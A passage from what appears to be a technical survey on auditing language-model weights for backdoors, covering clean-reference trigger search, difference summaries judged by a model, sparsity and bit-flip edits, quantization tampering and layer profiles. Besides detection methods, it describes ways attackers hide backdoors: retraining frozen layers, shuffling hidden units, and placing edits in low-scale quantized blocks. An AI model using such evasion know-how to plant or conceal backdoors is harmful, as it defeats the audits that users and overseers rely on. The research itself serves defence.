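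An outside auditor, who lacks the poisoned prompts, has to make do with a clean reference population.

### A clean reference population

Khilar shows how much such a population can matter. The method looks for the trigger in the same kind of matrices as the search above, in layers 0 to 8. For each token k, it measures how strongly the weight difference acts on that token:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the input matrices at one place in the model.

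In this formula, x(k) is the vector that the token typically has when it reaches the layer, and ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", which avoids running the suspect.

As mentioned earlier, the rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78, so a high score alone means little. Khilar therefore trains five more clean models and computes the same score for the difference between every two of them, which gives ten values per token. If μ(k) is their mean and d(k) their standard deviation, the corrected score is

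z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).

Suppose a token has an average score of 9 among the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1, and scores 10 in the suspect. Its z is 1, which is unremarkable. Another token averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and scores 5 in the suspect, so its z is 10, although its raw score is half as large. The second token is the better candidate because honest training of this base hardly ever changes how the model reacts to it.

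The method scores each token by its highest z over all the places it examines, then returns the token with the highest score, excluding punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters. Khilar raises the lowest fifth of the d(k) values to a common minimum so that very small values don't produce spurious results.

Khilar fixed these rules before building the triggers for the main test. The method returned a piece of the actual trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", for example, it returned "ledger". The models had also learned harmless decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording, such as "Quartz tally:", so finding a phrase familiar from training was not enough.

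In one comparison on the same weights, the corrected score found the trigger in three of three models and the raw score in none. The benefit of the correction varied between base models. In earlier tests, the raw score found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2, but none of three in GPT-2-medium or in Pythia-410m. The corrected score found all three in each of those two models. An auditor does not know in advance whether the raw score will work on a given base model, so leaving out the correction would risk missing the trigger.

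The clean models can learn a different task from the suspect. In a test with six triggers, the method found all six even when the clean models had trained on an unrelated task. The training recipe matters more. When Khilar used the highest z to test whether a model had a backdoor, two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate caused false alarms. Rescaling every ΔW to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor in that run.

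Normal variation also differs between base models, so clean fine-tunes of one cannot be used to set the normal range for another. In SmolLM2, the size of the change at a given place ranged from 4 percent below the median clean fine-tune to 5 percent above it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it ranged from about 40 percent below to 27 percent above.

Khilar also compared different references for a single trigger, "Zenith protocol:", in three training runs. The table gives the ranks of two of its tokens in each run:

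| Reference subtracted from the suspect | Ranks of "Zen" | Ranks of "protocol" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest twin with the same seed, corrected score | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clean fine-tune, raw score | 12, 37, 24 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Base model, raw score | 20, 168, 250 | 1, 3, 5 |

Subtracting a clean fine-tune worked better than subtracting the base model, presumably because it removed some of the changes that any fine-tuning of this base would make. Subtracting the honest twin worked better still, but that row also used the corrected score, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the twin.

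These results come from small models, with at most half a billion parameters, and a single artificial task. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 (chance is 0.5) at 7 billion. It is hard to say whether Khilar's method would do better on larger models. An attacker who knows the detection score can also train against it.

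### Judging a single model

Khilar's method returns a token, and somebody still has to decide whether it belongs to a backdoor. Bulut tested how well a language model can make that decision from a one-page summary of ΔW. In this test, if a prompt contains a phrase such as "the Beech trial", the backdoor makes the generated code send web requests to billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

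The summary has two tables. The first lists the tokens that best match the strongest output directions of ΔW and counts how many of 30 clean fine-tunes show each one. Bulut found that these directions showed both the old and the new ending in only 10 of 17 backdoored trial models, so the second table uses the whole change to the last layer's MLP. A script feeds 115 tokens from typical answers through this MLP, once with the old weights and once with the new ones, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. For a backdoored model, one row might show that "test" now raises the score of "invalid", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

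GPT-6 Astra read each summary together with six example tasks and a description of what the fine-tune was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2 percent). It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, and 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows.

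Outlier size did not distinguish the backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning. In one backdoored model, the row for "test" was 9.9 standard deviations above the average of the clean fine-tunes, but the most unusual row of a clean fine-tune was typically 5.8 to 14.2 standard deviations above the average of the other clean fine-tunes. A cutoff high enough to pass all clean trial models caught none of the 47 backdoors. The row's meaning distinguished it, since a request to a .test address has no reason to end in .invalid.

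A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, but it raised 26 false alarms, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. Over all of Bulut's test conditions, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Detection depended mostly on the comparison with clean models and the translation into words.

In a small trial with Gemma 3 1B, the outlier itself was more useful for telling backdoored models from clean ones. The top rows scored between 15.2 and 27.7 in the nine backdoored models and between 4.7 and 12.2 in the 27 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra judged all 36 correctly. It is too early to conclude that backdoors stand out more in larger models, but the signal did not shrink.

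The summary was much less effective for changes it was not designed to show. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table was empty, and the first table listed a form of "invalid" for just 7 of them.

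The backdoors in the adapters did work, and they were not hard to find by other means. Bulut also ran the base model and the suspect model on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that were more likely in the suspect. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes. An auditor who is willing to run the suspect model should also run this test.

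### From a shared base to a full rerun

In all of these experiments, the suspect and its reference come from the same base model, so subtracting one from the other cancels the weights from pretraining. Zhong and Raghunathan, Petrowitsch and colleagues, and Bulut subtract the base itself, and Khilar subtracts another fine-tune of it. None of these studies tests whether a backdoor is visible in the difference between a suspect and an honest full rerun.

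The sizes suggest that detecting a fine-tuned backdoor against the noise of a full rerun would be very difficult. Khilar's clean fine-tunes moved the weights by about 0.1 percent of their norm, while a full rerun ends up about 134 percent away, so the noise would be more than a thousand times as large as the entire fine-tune. Even if a backdoored fine-tune of the size Khilar reports put its whole change into one direction, it would reach only about one-fifteenth of the 1.5 percent threshold for independent noise.

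One experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when the pretrained weights do not cancel. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their monitor to the strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrices, with no subtraction. At a false alarm rate of about 10 percent, it flagged every triggered prompt in two of five models. In another it flagged 7 percent, no better than chance. Subtracting a full rerun probably leaves the strong directions of two trained matrices instead of one, so the result should be at least as hard to use. The two successes are also less helpful than they look, because the monitor ran on triggered prompts, which an auditor with only the weights would not have.

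If the developer has published both the base model and the fine-tuned one, an auditor can avoid the problem by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. The difference includes backdoors planted during fine-tuning, but not those from poisoned pretraining data, which are already in the base and cancel out.

A repeated fine-tune is closer to what these studies tested. Chang and colleagues found that two runs with the same seed ended up only a fifth as far apart as runs with different seeds. But adding poisoned examples to a training set also changes which ordinary examples share a batch and when the model sees them, so the honest part of the suspect's training would differ from the auditor's repeat about as much as if the seed had been different. The auditor therefore shouldn't count on less noise than there is between Khilar's clean models. The clean population should include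 runs with different seeds and data orders, because otherwise this ordinary variation could look like an edit.

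## Sparsity: changes confined to few weights

Fine-tuning spreads a backdoor over nearly every weight it trains. An attacker can instead change only a few chosen weights. Such an edit may be far smaller than the noise and have no dominant direction, so it can pass both the norm test and the singular-value test. To find it, the auditor has to look at the individual entries of ΔW.

### Three meanings of sparsity

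The simplest measure is the share of weights that stay exactly the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, call this the update sparsity:

1 − (number of nonzero entries of ΔW) / N,

where N is the number of weights. A weight that moves by one rounding step counts as much as one that doubles.

Another measure of sparsity is the share of the change's energy (its squared norm) in its largest entries. In a matrix of independent normal noise, the largest 1 percent of entries hold about 8 percent of the energy. If they held 90 percent, the change would be highly concentrated, even if no entry were exactly zero.

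In structured sparsity, the changes fill whole rows, columns or attention heads and leave the others unchanged. In the MLP output matrix of the running example, each column corresponds to one hidden unit, so changing what one unit adds to the token's vector alters only that unit's column.

These measures can disagree. An honest update may leave 99 percent of the weights unchanged and scatter the remaining changes over every row.

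### What localized trojans change

Early attacks of this kind targeted image classifiers. In the subnet replacement attack of Qi and colleagues (2022), the attacker trains a narrow chain of units that responds only to the trigger, writes it over some of the finished model's units, and cuts the chain's connections to the other units. The handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues (2022) need no poisoned training, because the attacker adjusts the weights of chosen neurons directly. In the running example, one hidden unit has 4,096 weights in each of its layer's three MLP matrices, so replacing one unit in each of the 32 layers would change 393,216 weights, or about 0.005 percent of the model.

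Someone with access to the computer that runs the model can change even less, by flipping single bits in its memory. For a bfloat16 weight of 0.02, flipping the last bit changes the value by 0.00012, flipping the sign bit changes it by 0.04, and flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by about 3 × 10³⁸.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, some of them made with bit flips. The detector examines only the final layer, which has one list of weights and one bias for each class. A backdoor has to raise the score of its target class, which usually leaves that class with an unusual bias or set of weights. The detector caught 97.17 percent of the backdoored models and flagged 0.95 percent of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. But a language model chooses among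 tens of thousands of tokens, and its hidden behaviour need not favour any single token.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. It concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are reference models for comparison, and that the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant in large models.

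Embedding-row edits are among the smallest attacks on language models. Khilar reports that TrojFM, the 2024 attack described earlier, changes 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ percent of the weights in Llama 3 8B. That would be about 1,600 weights, fewer than the 4,096 in a single embedding row, so the figure is probably right only to an order of magnitude.

An edit confined to a few rows of the embedding table is easy to find if the other rows have hardly moved. Khilar describes an older defence for BERT, an early language model, that scores each vocabulary item by how far its row has moved, divided by the logarithm of the item's frequency. Trigger words scored 0.4353 and ordinary words less than 0.1. The division presumably compensates for the extra updates that common words' rows get in any training run. The score cannot detect an attack that leaves the embedding table unchanged, as in Khilar's own backdoored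 models.

### Testing entries one by one

Suppose the N entries of ΔW are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that an entry exceeds xσ falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the largest of N entries should be near the point where N·exp(−x²/2) = 1. Solving for x gives

largest entry ≈ σ√(2 ln N).

This limit is about 6σ for the 58.7 million entries of the running example and 6.8σ for all 8 billion weights of the model. It rises so slowly that a large model is barely harder to test than a small one, provided the auditor has a close reference to subtract. With a threshold of 7σ, noise alone would cause a false alarm somewhere in the model about 2 percent of the time.

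Suppose an attacker changes 100 scattered weights in the example matrix by 20σ each. The norm of this edit is √100 × 20σ = 200σ, the same as the rank-one edit in the section on rank. But the changes are mostly in different rows and columns, so the edit has about 100 separate directions with a strength of about 20σ each, below the 87.5σ needed to produce an outlying singular value. Even two changes in the same row would combine to only 28σ.

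The table compares edits that all have norm 200σ. The values are typical ones for independent noise:

| Edit | Change per altered weight | Largest entry | Largest singular value | Largest column norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise alone) | – | 6σ | 184σ | 67σ |
| Rank-one, over the whole matrix | 0.026σ | 6σ | 245σ | 67σ |
| 100 scattered weights | 20σ | 22σ | 184σ | 69σ |
| One whole column | 3.1σ | 7σ | 245σ | 210σ |

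An auditor should check both individual entries, which expose the scattered edit, and singular values, which expose the rank-one edit. Comparing the norms of whole columns is a better way to find a change to one hidden unit. As in the earlier test for a known input pattern, an edit with a norm of 21σ stands out by about five standard deviations, which is rare even among 14,336 columns. If spread evenly over the column, such an edit changes each weight by only a third of σ. The same applies to an embedding row.

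### Many weak changes

An attacker can also make many changes that are each too weak to stand out. Suppose the edit moves 20,000 weights of the example matrix by 2σ each. The largest of them would typically end up near 6σ, no higher than noise alone can reach. But the edit increases the number of moderately large entries. Noise puts about 27,300 entries beyond 3.5σ, with a standard deviation of 165, and the edit adds about 1,300 more, an excess of eight standard deviations.

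The auditor does not know in advance that 3.5σ is a good cutoff. Higher criticism, a statistic that Donoho and Jin analysed in 2004, solves this by trying every cutoff. For each one, it counts the entries beyond the cutoff, subtracts the count expected from noise, and divides by the standard deviation of the count under noise. The result is the largest of these ratios. In theory, it can detect sparse, weak changes in normal noise almost whenever any test can, and the auditor does not need to know their number or strength.

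The method depends on knowing the noise precisely. In the example, the excess is only 5 percent of the expected count, and a 0.4 percent error in σ or slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution's would produce about the same excess. An auditor would have to measure the expected counts in honest reproductions instead of calculating them from a formula.

### Why honest updates look sparse

Because of rounding, stored weights are rarely as smooth as normal noise. During training, developers commonly keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 to run the model. Near 0.025, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a master weight starts on one of these numbers, its rounded copy changes only after the master moves half that distance, about 0.00006. For a weight w, the threshold is roughly |w|/256, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) note in *Understanding and Exploiting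 Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

This matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on its own answers by rewarding the good ones. Its learning rates are often near 10⁻⁶, and a weight moves roughly that far in one step. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, counted unchanged weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose median weight was 0.025. In bfloat16, 99.42 percent of the weights were unchanged after one step and 98.84 percent after four. At 10⁻⁶ per step, a median weight has to move in the same direction for about 61 steps before its stored value changes.

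In a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseRL-Sync* that each update changed about 99.5 percent of the weights in the 32-bit master copy. The same updates changed 2.4 percent of the weights in float16, 0.6 percent in bfloat16 and 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format. The changes were spread widely, leaving only 5 to 6 percent of the model's tensors unchanged after an update.

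Researchers have disagreed about why longer runs produce sparse changes. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO) and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights had not changed, compared with 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. They suggested that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork, mainly because the training examples resemble what the model would already write. Consistent with this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left about 7 percent unchanged.

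In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own training in 32-bit precision. The resulting models performed identically, but their weight changes were no longer sparse. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the sparsity also largely disappeared at a higher learning rate. They also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for counting two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵, because bfloat16 weights smaller than about 0.002 can move by a full rounding step without exceeding that limit. With an exact comparison on a newer set of models, 36 to 92 percent of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

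The replies make a strong case that rounding produces the exact zeros, but they do not show that the remaining changes fall at random. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same base with different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 percent, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. When the researchers rotated the weights of some layers without changing what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level, so the pattern comes from the base model.

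Honest training can thus produce both exact zeros and structured sparsity. An auditor who finds a few striped rows of changes in a matrix should first check whether clean fine-tunes of the same base have the same stripes. The singular values may look ordinary even when the update is sparse, since the sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had on average more than 99 percent of the maximum rank.

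### What unchanged and changed weights show

A bfloat16 weight can stay unchanged even if the optimizer moved its master copy at every step, because the master may not have reached the rounding threshold. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, estimate that the rounded copy lags 50 to 150 steps behind the master. In some of their runs, the saved 32-bit model scored 12 to 50 points lower than the bfloat16 copy made from it. A comparison is therefore only meaningful if the auditor knows which copy the developer published.

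Exact zeros can still be a clue when they fill whole layers, since full fine-tuning would normally change at least some weights there. But an attacker can easily remove this clue. Khilar first trained backdoors with the early layers frozen, which left their weights exactly equal to the base model's. Further training on clean data then gave those layers ordinary-looking changes, and a test for exact zeros no longer detected anything. Khilar's trigger search still worked on 10 of 12 such models.

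A changed weight can be much stronger evidence. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that Adam, with standard settings, moves a weight by at most ten times the learning rate in one step, so no weight can move by more than 0.0001 in the first ten steps of a run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A bfloat16 weight of 0.1 has to move by 0.00024 before its stored value changes. If the run started from bfloat16 weights and a weight of that size has changed after ten steps, the declared training cannot have caused the change. An auditor could check every weight this way, and large weights would be the most informative.

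The ordinary 6σ rule raises too many false alarms when noise is sparse. Suppose two honest runs differ in 1 percent of a matrix's weights, each by one rounding step of the same size. The root-mean-square difference σ is then a tenth of a step, which puts every differing weight at 10σ. In the running example, the auditor would raise a false alarm for each of the 587,000 differing weights. Counting rounding steps works better. The auditor would easily notice a planted change of twenty steps, though not a change of one step, because the honest differences are the same size.

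The baseline may soon change, because Nazemi and colleagues and Gao and Gao both recommend stochastic rounding, which rounds a weight up or down at random, with probabilities set by its distance from each neighbouring value. Small updates then have an effect on average. For example, a weight of 0.025 that has moved up by 10⁻⁶ has about a 0.8 percent chance of rounding to the next value. This adds a source of noise for auditors, because two honest bfloat16 copies of the same master will differ unless the developer records the random numbers.

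### How much room a quantized model leaves

Many people run a compressed version of a model made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai studied how well such a person could hide edits in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). In the common 4-bit format they tested, each weight becomes a small integer code, and a block of weights shares a scale that converts the codes back into approximate weights. The software searches for the best scale for each block. Different compilers can round the sums in this search differently, so two honest conversions of the same model may produce different scales and codes.

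Liu and Tsai measured changes relative to s, the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, rather than σ, the standard deviation of the noise. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an honest rebuild with a different compiler setting changed 0.22 percent of the weights, half of them by less than 0.014s. Tampering with a code changes the weight by at least one step, which is typically about 0.27s, or roughly 20 times as much. Editing fewer weights does not make this step smaller.

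The simplest test is to count the weights that differ by more than 0.1s. For the most similar pair of builds, this test reliably detected random one-step edits once they affected 0.02 percent of a matrix's weights. For the least similar pairs, the threshold was 0.1 percent. An auditor who does not know which build to expect has to allow for all of them, which raises the detection floor for the whole model to about 0.2 percent. At that level, up to about 2 million edits among 1.1 billion 4-bit weights could go undetected. If the auditor knows the pair of builds, that number falls to about 200,000.

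An attacker might instead make a few large edits, which hardly affect the count. The largest difference between honest builds was 2.36s. Moving a single code as far as possible produced a difference of 2.40s to 2.52s, so testing the largest difference detected even one such edit, though by a small margin.

An attacker can evade both tests by choosing carefully which weights to change. About 0.43 percent of the 4-bit weights are in blocks with such small scales that a full step stays below 0.1s. An attacker could change all 4.7 million of them unnoticed, although the total change would be four to eight times smaller than with random placement. A targeted edit needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai changed the embedding row of a single token, keeping every change at or below 0.1s, and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts,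 and none of their statistical tests detected it.

Counting and measuring changes therefore cannot rule out a small, well-chosen edit as long as honest copies differ. In this case, one compiler option removes the difference. It fixes how the software rounds combined multiplications and additions, and with it both tested platforms produced identical files in all four formats. The measured loss in quality was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who uses the same option can compare file hashes, and even one altered code will cause a mismatch.

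## Layer distribution: where the difference sits

The layer profile, the last of the four measures, lists the size of the weight difference for every matrix in every layer. In the running example, it has seven entries for each of the 32 layers, or 224 in total, plus one each for the embedding table and the output matrix.

### Choosing a scale

The simplest entry for matrix i is its difference as a share of the reference matrix's norm:

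p_i = ‖ΔW_i‖ / ‖W_R,i‖.

This makes large and small matrices comparable, but it doesn't show what is normal for each one. Honest training changes some matrices more than others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports averages for four clean adapters that taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. The typical change to a single weight was 1.7 times as large in the MLP's gate matrix as in the attention key matrix, so a change that is ordinary in the gate matrix could be suspicious in the key matrix.

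An auditor with several honest runs can instead correct each entry in the way that Khilar corrects token scores:

z_i = (p_i − μ_i) / d_i,

where μ_i and d_i are the mean and standard deviation of p_i among those runs. In GPT-2-medium, Khilar's clean fine-tunes ranged from 15 percent below the median size to 20 percent above it, a much wider range than in SmolLM2. Dividing the whole profile by its own median removes most of the effect of a different learning rate and leaves any single matrix that stands out.

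### Expected profiles

The table shows where each kind of change should appear if nothing else differs between the two models.

| Change | Where it appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction noise | Nearly every tensor | Measured after one step of pretraining |
| ROME edit | One MLP output matrix in a middle layer | Follows from the method |
| MEMIT edit | MLP output matrices of a few neighbouring layers, such as 3 to 8 in GPT-J | Follows from the method |
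| BadEdit backdoor | Usually three neighbouring MLP output matrices | Follows from the method |
| Full fine-tuning | All trained layers | Measured |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Only the matrices with adapters | Follows from the method |
| Frozen layers | Exact zeros | Follows from the method |

If the reference is an inexact reproduction, noise makes the differences in unedited layers nonzero. A ROME edit then appears as one large difference among many small ones, and a MEMIT edit as a short run of large differences in consecutive layers. MEMIT assigns each of these layers about the same share of the edit, but the weight changes need not have equal norms, so the differences may vary in size.

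A fine-tuned backdoor has no such landmark. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares the four clean adapters with 30 backdoored ones, each trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the backdoored adapters label an injection as harmless. On average, their weight changes were larger than those of the clean adapters by 1.9 to 2.9 percent in the MLP matrices and 0.4 to 1.4 percent in the attention matrices. The standard deviation of the 196 entries in the profile was higher in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one.

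The separation is perfect but narrow. The lowest backdoored adapter was only 1 percent above the highest clean one, and a fifth clean adapter would have had a one in five chance of setting a new maximum. Size also explains part of the effect, because a profile that grows by 2 percent everywhere has a 2 percent larger standard deviation.

Retraining frozen layers on clean data, the disguise described earlier, also makes the distribution of changes across layers look more ordinary. In Khilar's GPT-2-medium models, the changes in those layers reached about half the normal size after one epoch and 86 percent after eight. The backdoors still worked on 98 percent of triggered prompts.

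### The running example, one matrix at a time

In the norm example, an edit with 5 percent of one MLP output matrix's norm was only about a quarter as long as the whole model's noise after 100 steps of pretraining. If that noise spreads evenly over the model, it amounts to 1.9 percent of this one matrix's norm. Within the matrix, the edit is then 5/1.9, or about 2.6 times, as long as the noise. The measured difference is

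√(1.9² + 5²) = 5.3 percent

of the matrix's norm, 2.8 times what noise alone would give. The comparison improves by a factor of about 12 because the noise in all the other matrices no longer counts.

This assumes the noise is spread evenly across matrices, but some may have more than others. If this matrix had twice the average noise, the edit would still increase the length of its difference by 65 percent.

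For a full rerun, looking at each matrix separately doesn't help enough. The noise is about 134 percent of the matrix's norm, so the edit's norm is 3.7 percent of the noise's and increases the norm of the difference by only 0.07 percent.

### Testing hundreds of matrices

If an auditor tests all 224 matrices and each test wrongly flags an honest matrix 5 percent of the time, an honest model will produce about 11 false alarms. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the whole model at 5 percent, the auditor can lower the rate for each matrix to 5 percent divided by 224, or about 0.02 percent. If honest sizes follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

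If the size of the noise in a matrix varies by 5 percent from run to run, the auditor flags any matrix whose difference has a norm at least 17.5 percent above average. After 100 steps of pretraining, the smallest detectable edit is about 1.2 percent of the matrix's norm, compared with 0.8 percent if the auditor knows which matrix to check. The 5 percent edit would be detectable even if the size of honest noise varied by 50 percent.

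Dividing the false alarm risk among the matrices is impractical without assuming that the noise is normally distributed. An auditor would need 4,479 honest runs to give each matrix a false alarm rate of 1 in 4,480 by ranking it against them. Comparing the suspect's highest z with the highest z of each honest run takes only 19 honest runs for a 5 percent false alarm rate, and it also works if the noise in different matrices is correlated. Khilar handles the search over layers this way, recomputing the maximum for every pair of clean models.

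But the maximum can mislead, because a place with erratic scores can outscore one with a real signal. In Khilar's scans, the highest score from a clean model was 16 times as large at some places as at others. For one backdoored model, scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but scanning every layer from 0 to 20 missed it. When Khilar divided each score by the highest clean score at the same place, the number of ordinary backdoors found fell from eight of eight to three. The clean maxima were unreliable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models. They were also highest in the layers with the strongest trigger signals, so the division removed signal along with noise.

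Testing matrices separately can also miss an edit that is spread over several layers. Suppose an attacker splits the 5 percent edit equally between six neighbouring layers, so that each part is 0.83 percent of its matrix's norm. Each part lengthens the difference in its matrix by about 9 percent, which is below the threshold of 17.5 percent. But if the noise varies independently between layers, the average over six layers has a standard deviation of only 2 percent, so a 9 percent increase is 4.5 standard deviations. A model with 32 layers has only 27 runs of six neighbouring layers, and the threshold for 27 tests is about 2.9 standard deviations. An auditor should therefore test short runs of layers as well as single matrices.

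### Early layers or late ones

An attacker can choose from many layers to edit. Li and colleagues put their BadEdit backdoors in layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL by default, then tried other layers. The attack succeeded close to 100 percent of the time in layers 15 to 35, but was much less effective in the first ten and last five of the model's 48 layers. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed wherever they put the backdoor. An auditor who checks only the layers that seem to store facts could easily miss such an edit. However, these tests measured only how well the attack works in each layer, and a backdoor that works well in a layer may not be easy to detect there.

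The studies seem to disagree about detection. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on the attention matrices of a single layer in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It described each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each attention matrix, and trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored examples per model. With the adapters in layer 21, the classifier labeled all 100 test adapters correctly for every model.

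They then moved the adapter to other layers and scored how well the clean and backdoored adapters separated. The score was 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9, but 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. It averages four measures, each rescaled so that the worst setting tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. Layer 9 was therefore among the worst layers tested, but backdoors there may still have been detectable.

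Khilar's trigger search, by contrast, succeeded while reading only layers 0 to 8. Khilar attributes the disagreement to how the models were trained. An adapter confined to layer 21 leaves no early changes to read, whereas full fine-tuning can change how the first layers react to the trigger. When Khilar froze layers 0 to 5, the signal moved to layers that the attacker could still train, and the trigger's rank fell into the thousands in layers 0 to 4 but was 1 in layers 6 and 8.

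The two methods also look for different parts of the backdoor. Khilar searches for the trigger in matrices that take in a token's vector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the top direction of the attention output matrix in layer 21 often pointed to the behaviour, in this case words beginning with "HACK". The results of Petrowitsch and colleagues fit this division. In their models, output matrices were poor indicators of the hidden behaviour in layers 0 to 7, but input matrices in the same layers could point to the trigger. A profile should therefore list input and output matrices separately, because a total for each layer would mix the two signals.

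The two adapter studies also found that different measures worked better. Both report the probability that a measure ranks a random backdoored adapter on the correct side of a random clean one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measures based on the norm did well, while most measures of how far a few directions dominate reached only 52 to 64 percent. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the norm reached 57 to 61 percent and the top direction's share 75 to 83 percent. This is probably because their clean adapters came from eight different data sets, so the norm also varied with the task, whereas all the adapters in the other study had learned the same task. A norm profile may be useful only when the clean models used for comparison had similar training.

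### Location and cause

A large or unusual difference in a layer does not prove that the backdoor works through that layer. Khilar took every weight that the trigger search had read and restored it to its base-model value, and the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time. The search had found a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor did not depend on.

Khilar also restored stretches of layers. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor. It stopped working only after Khilar had restored the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, so several layers seem able to do the same job. The trace can outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, the search still ranked the trigger first after retraining had destroyed the backdoor.

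Khilar compares this with a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the layer where a model appears to store a fact is a poor guide to the best layer for changing it. One finding is about traces of training and the other is about targets for editing, but both are reasons not to assume that the place where something shows up is the place that controls it.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* includes a more direct comparison of size and effect. The experiment ran a backdoored adapter on 30 triggered prompts, on which it succeeded 73 percent of the time. It then replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. The table shows the lowest success rate for each type:

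| Matrix | Growth from clean to backdoored adapters | Lowest attack success after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention value | 0.4% | 47% |
| MLP gate | 2.9% | 10% |
| MLP output | 1.9% | 3% |

The gate matrix had grown the most, but replacing the MLP output matrix's results in layers 18 to 21 did more to disable the backdoor. The comparison covered only one backdoored adapter and one clean adapter, so the order might differ in others. Still, an auditor who undid only the largest change could leave the backdoor working.

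### Putting hidden units in the same order

As mentioned at the start, subtracting weights works only if both models have their hidden units in the same order. To see why reordering them leaves the function unchanged, write an MLP as W_out f(W_in h), where f acts on each hidden unit separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

W_out f(W_in h) = (W_out Pᵀ) f(P W_in h).

In the running example, an attacker would have to reorder the two input matrices and the output matrix of a layer together.

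After a random shuffle, nearly every column of the output matrix is compared with an unrelated one. Even if nothing else has changed, the norm of the difference is about √2 times the matrix's norm (141 percent), slightly more than the noise of a full rerun. In the profile, the differences for the three MLP matrices would rise sharply, while those for the attention matrices in the same layer would not change.

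To hide their whale backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled the hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two, which introduces no rounding errors. The model's behavior didn't change, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 101st with their best method, and from 28th to 2,032nd with the simplest decoding. Methods that compare the models' outputs or internal vectors gave the same ranks as before.

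An auditor can undo the shuffle by pairing each hidden unit with the most similar one in the reference. This should be easy after a light fine-tune, because each unit's weights have barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle units, so a shuffle is itself suspicious. Two pretraining runs with different seeds have no common order to restore, so any matching between them is approximate.

### Signatures that ignore the order

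It is also possible to compare layers without matching their units. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply each layer's MLP matrices together:

M = W_out W_in.

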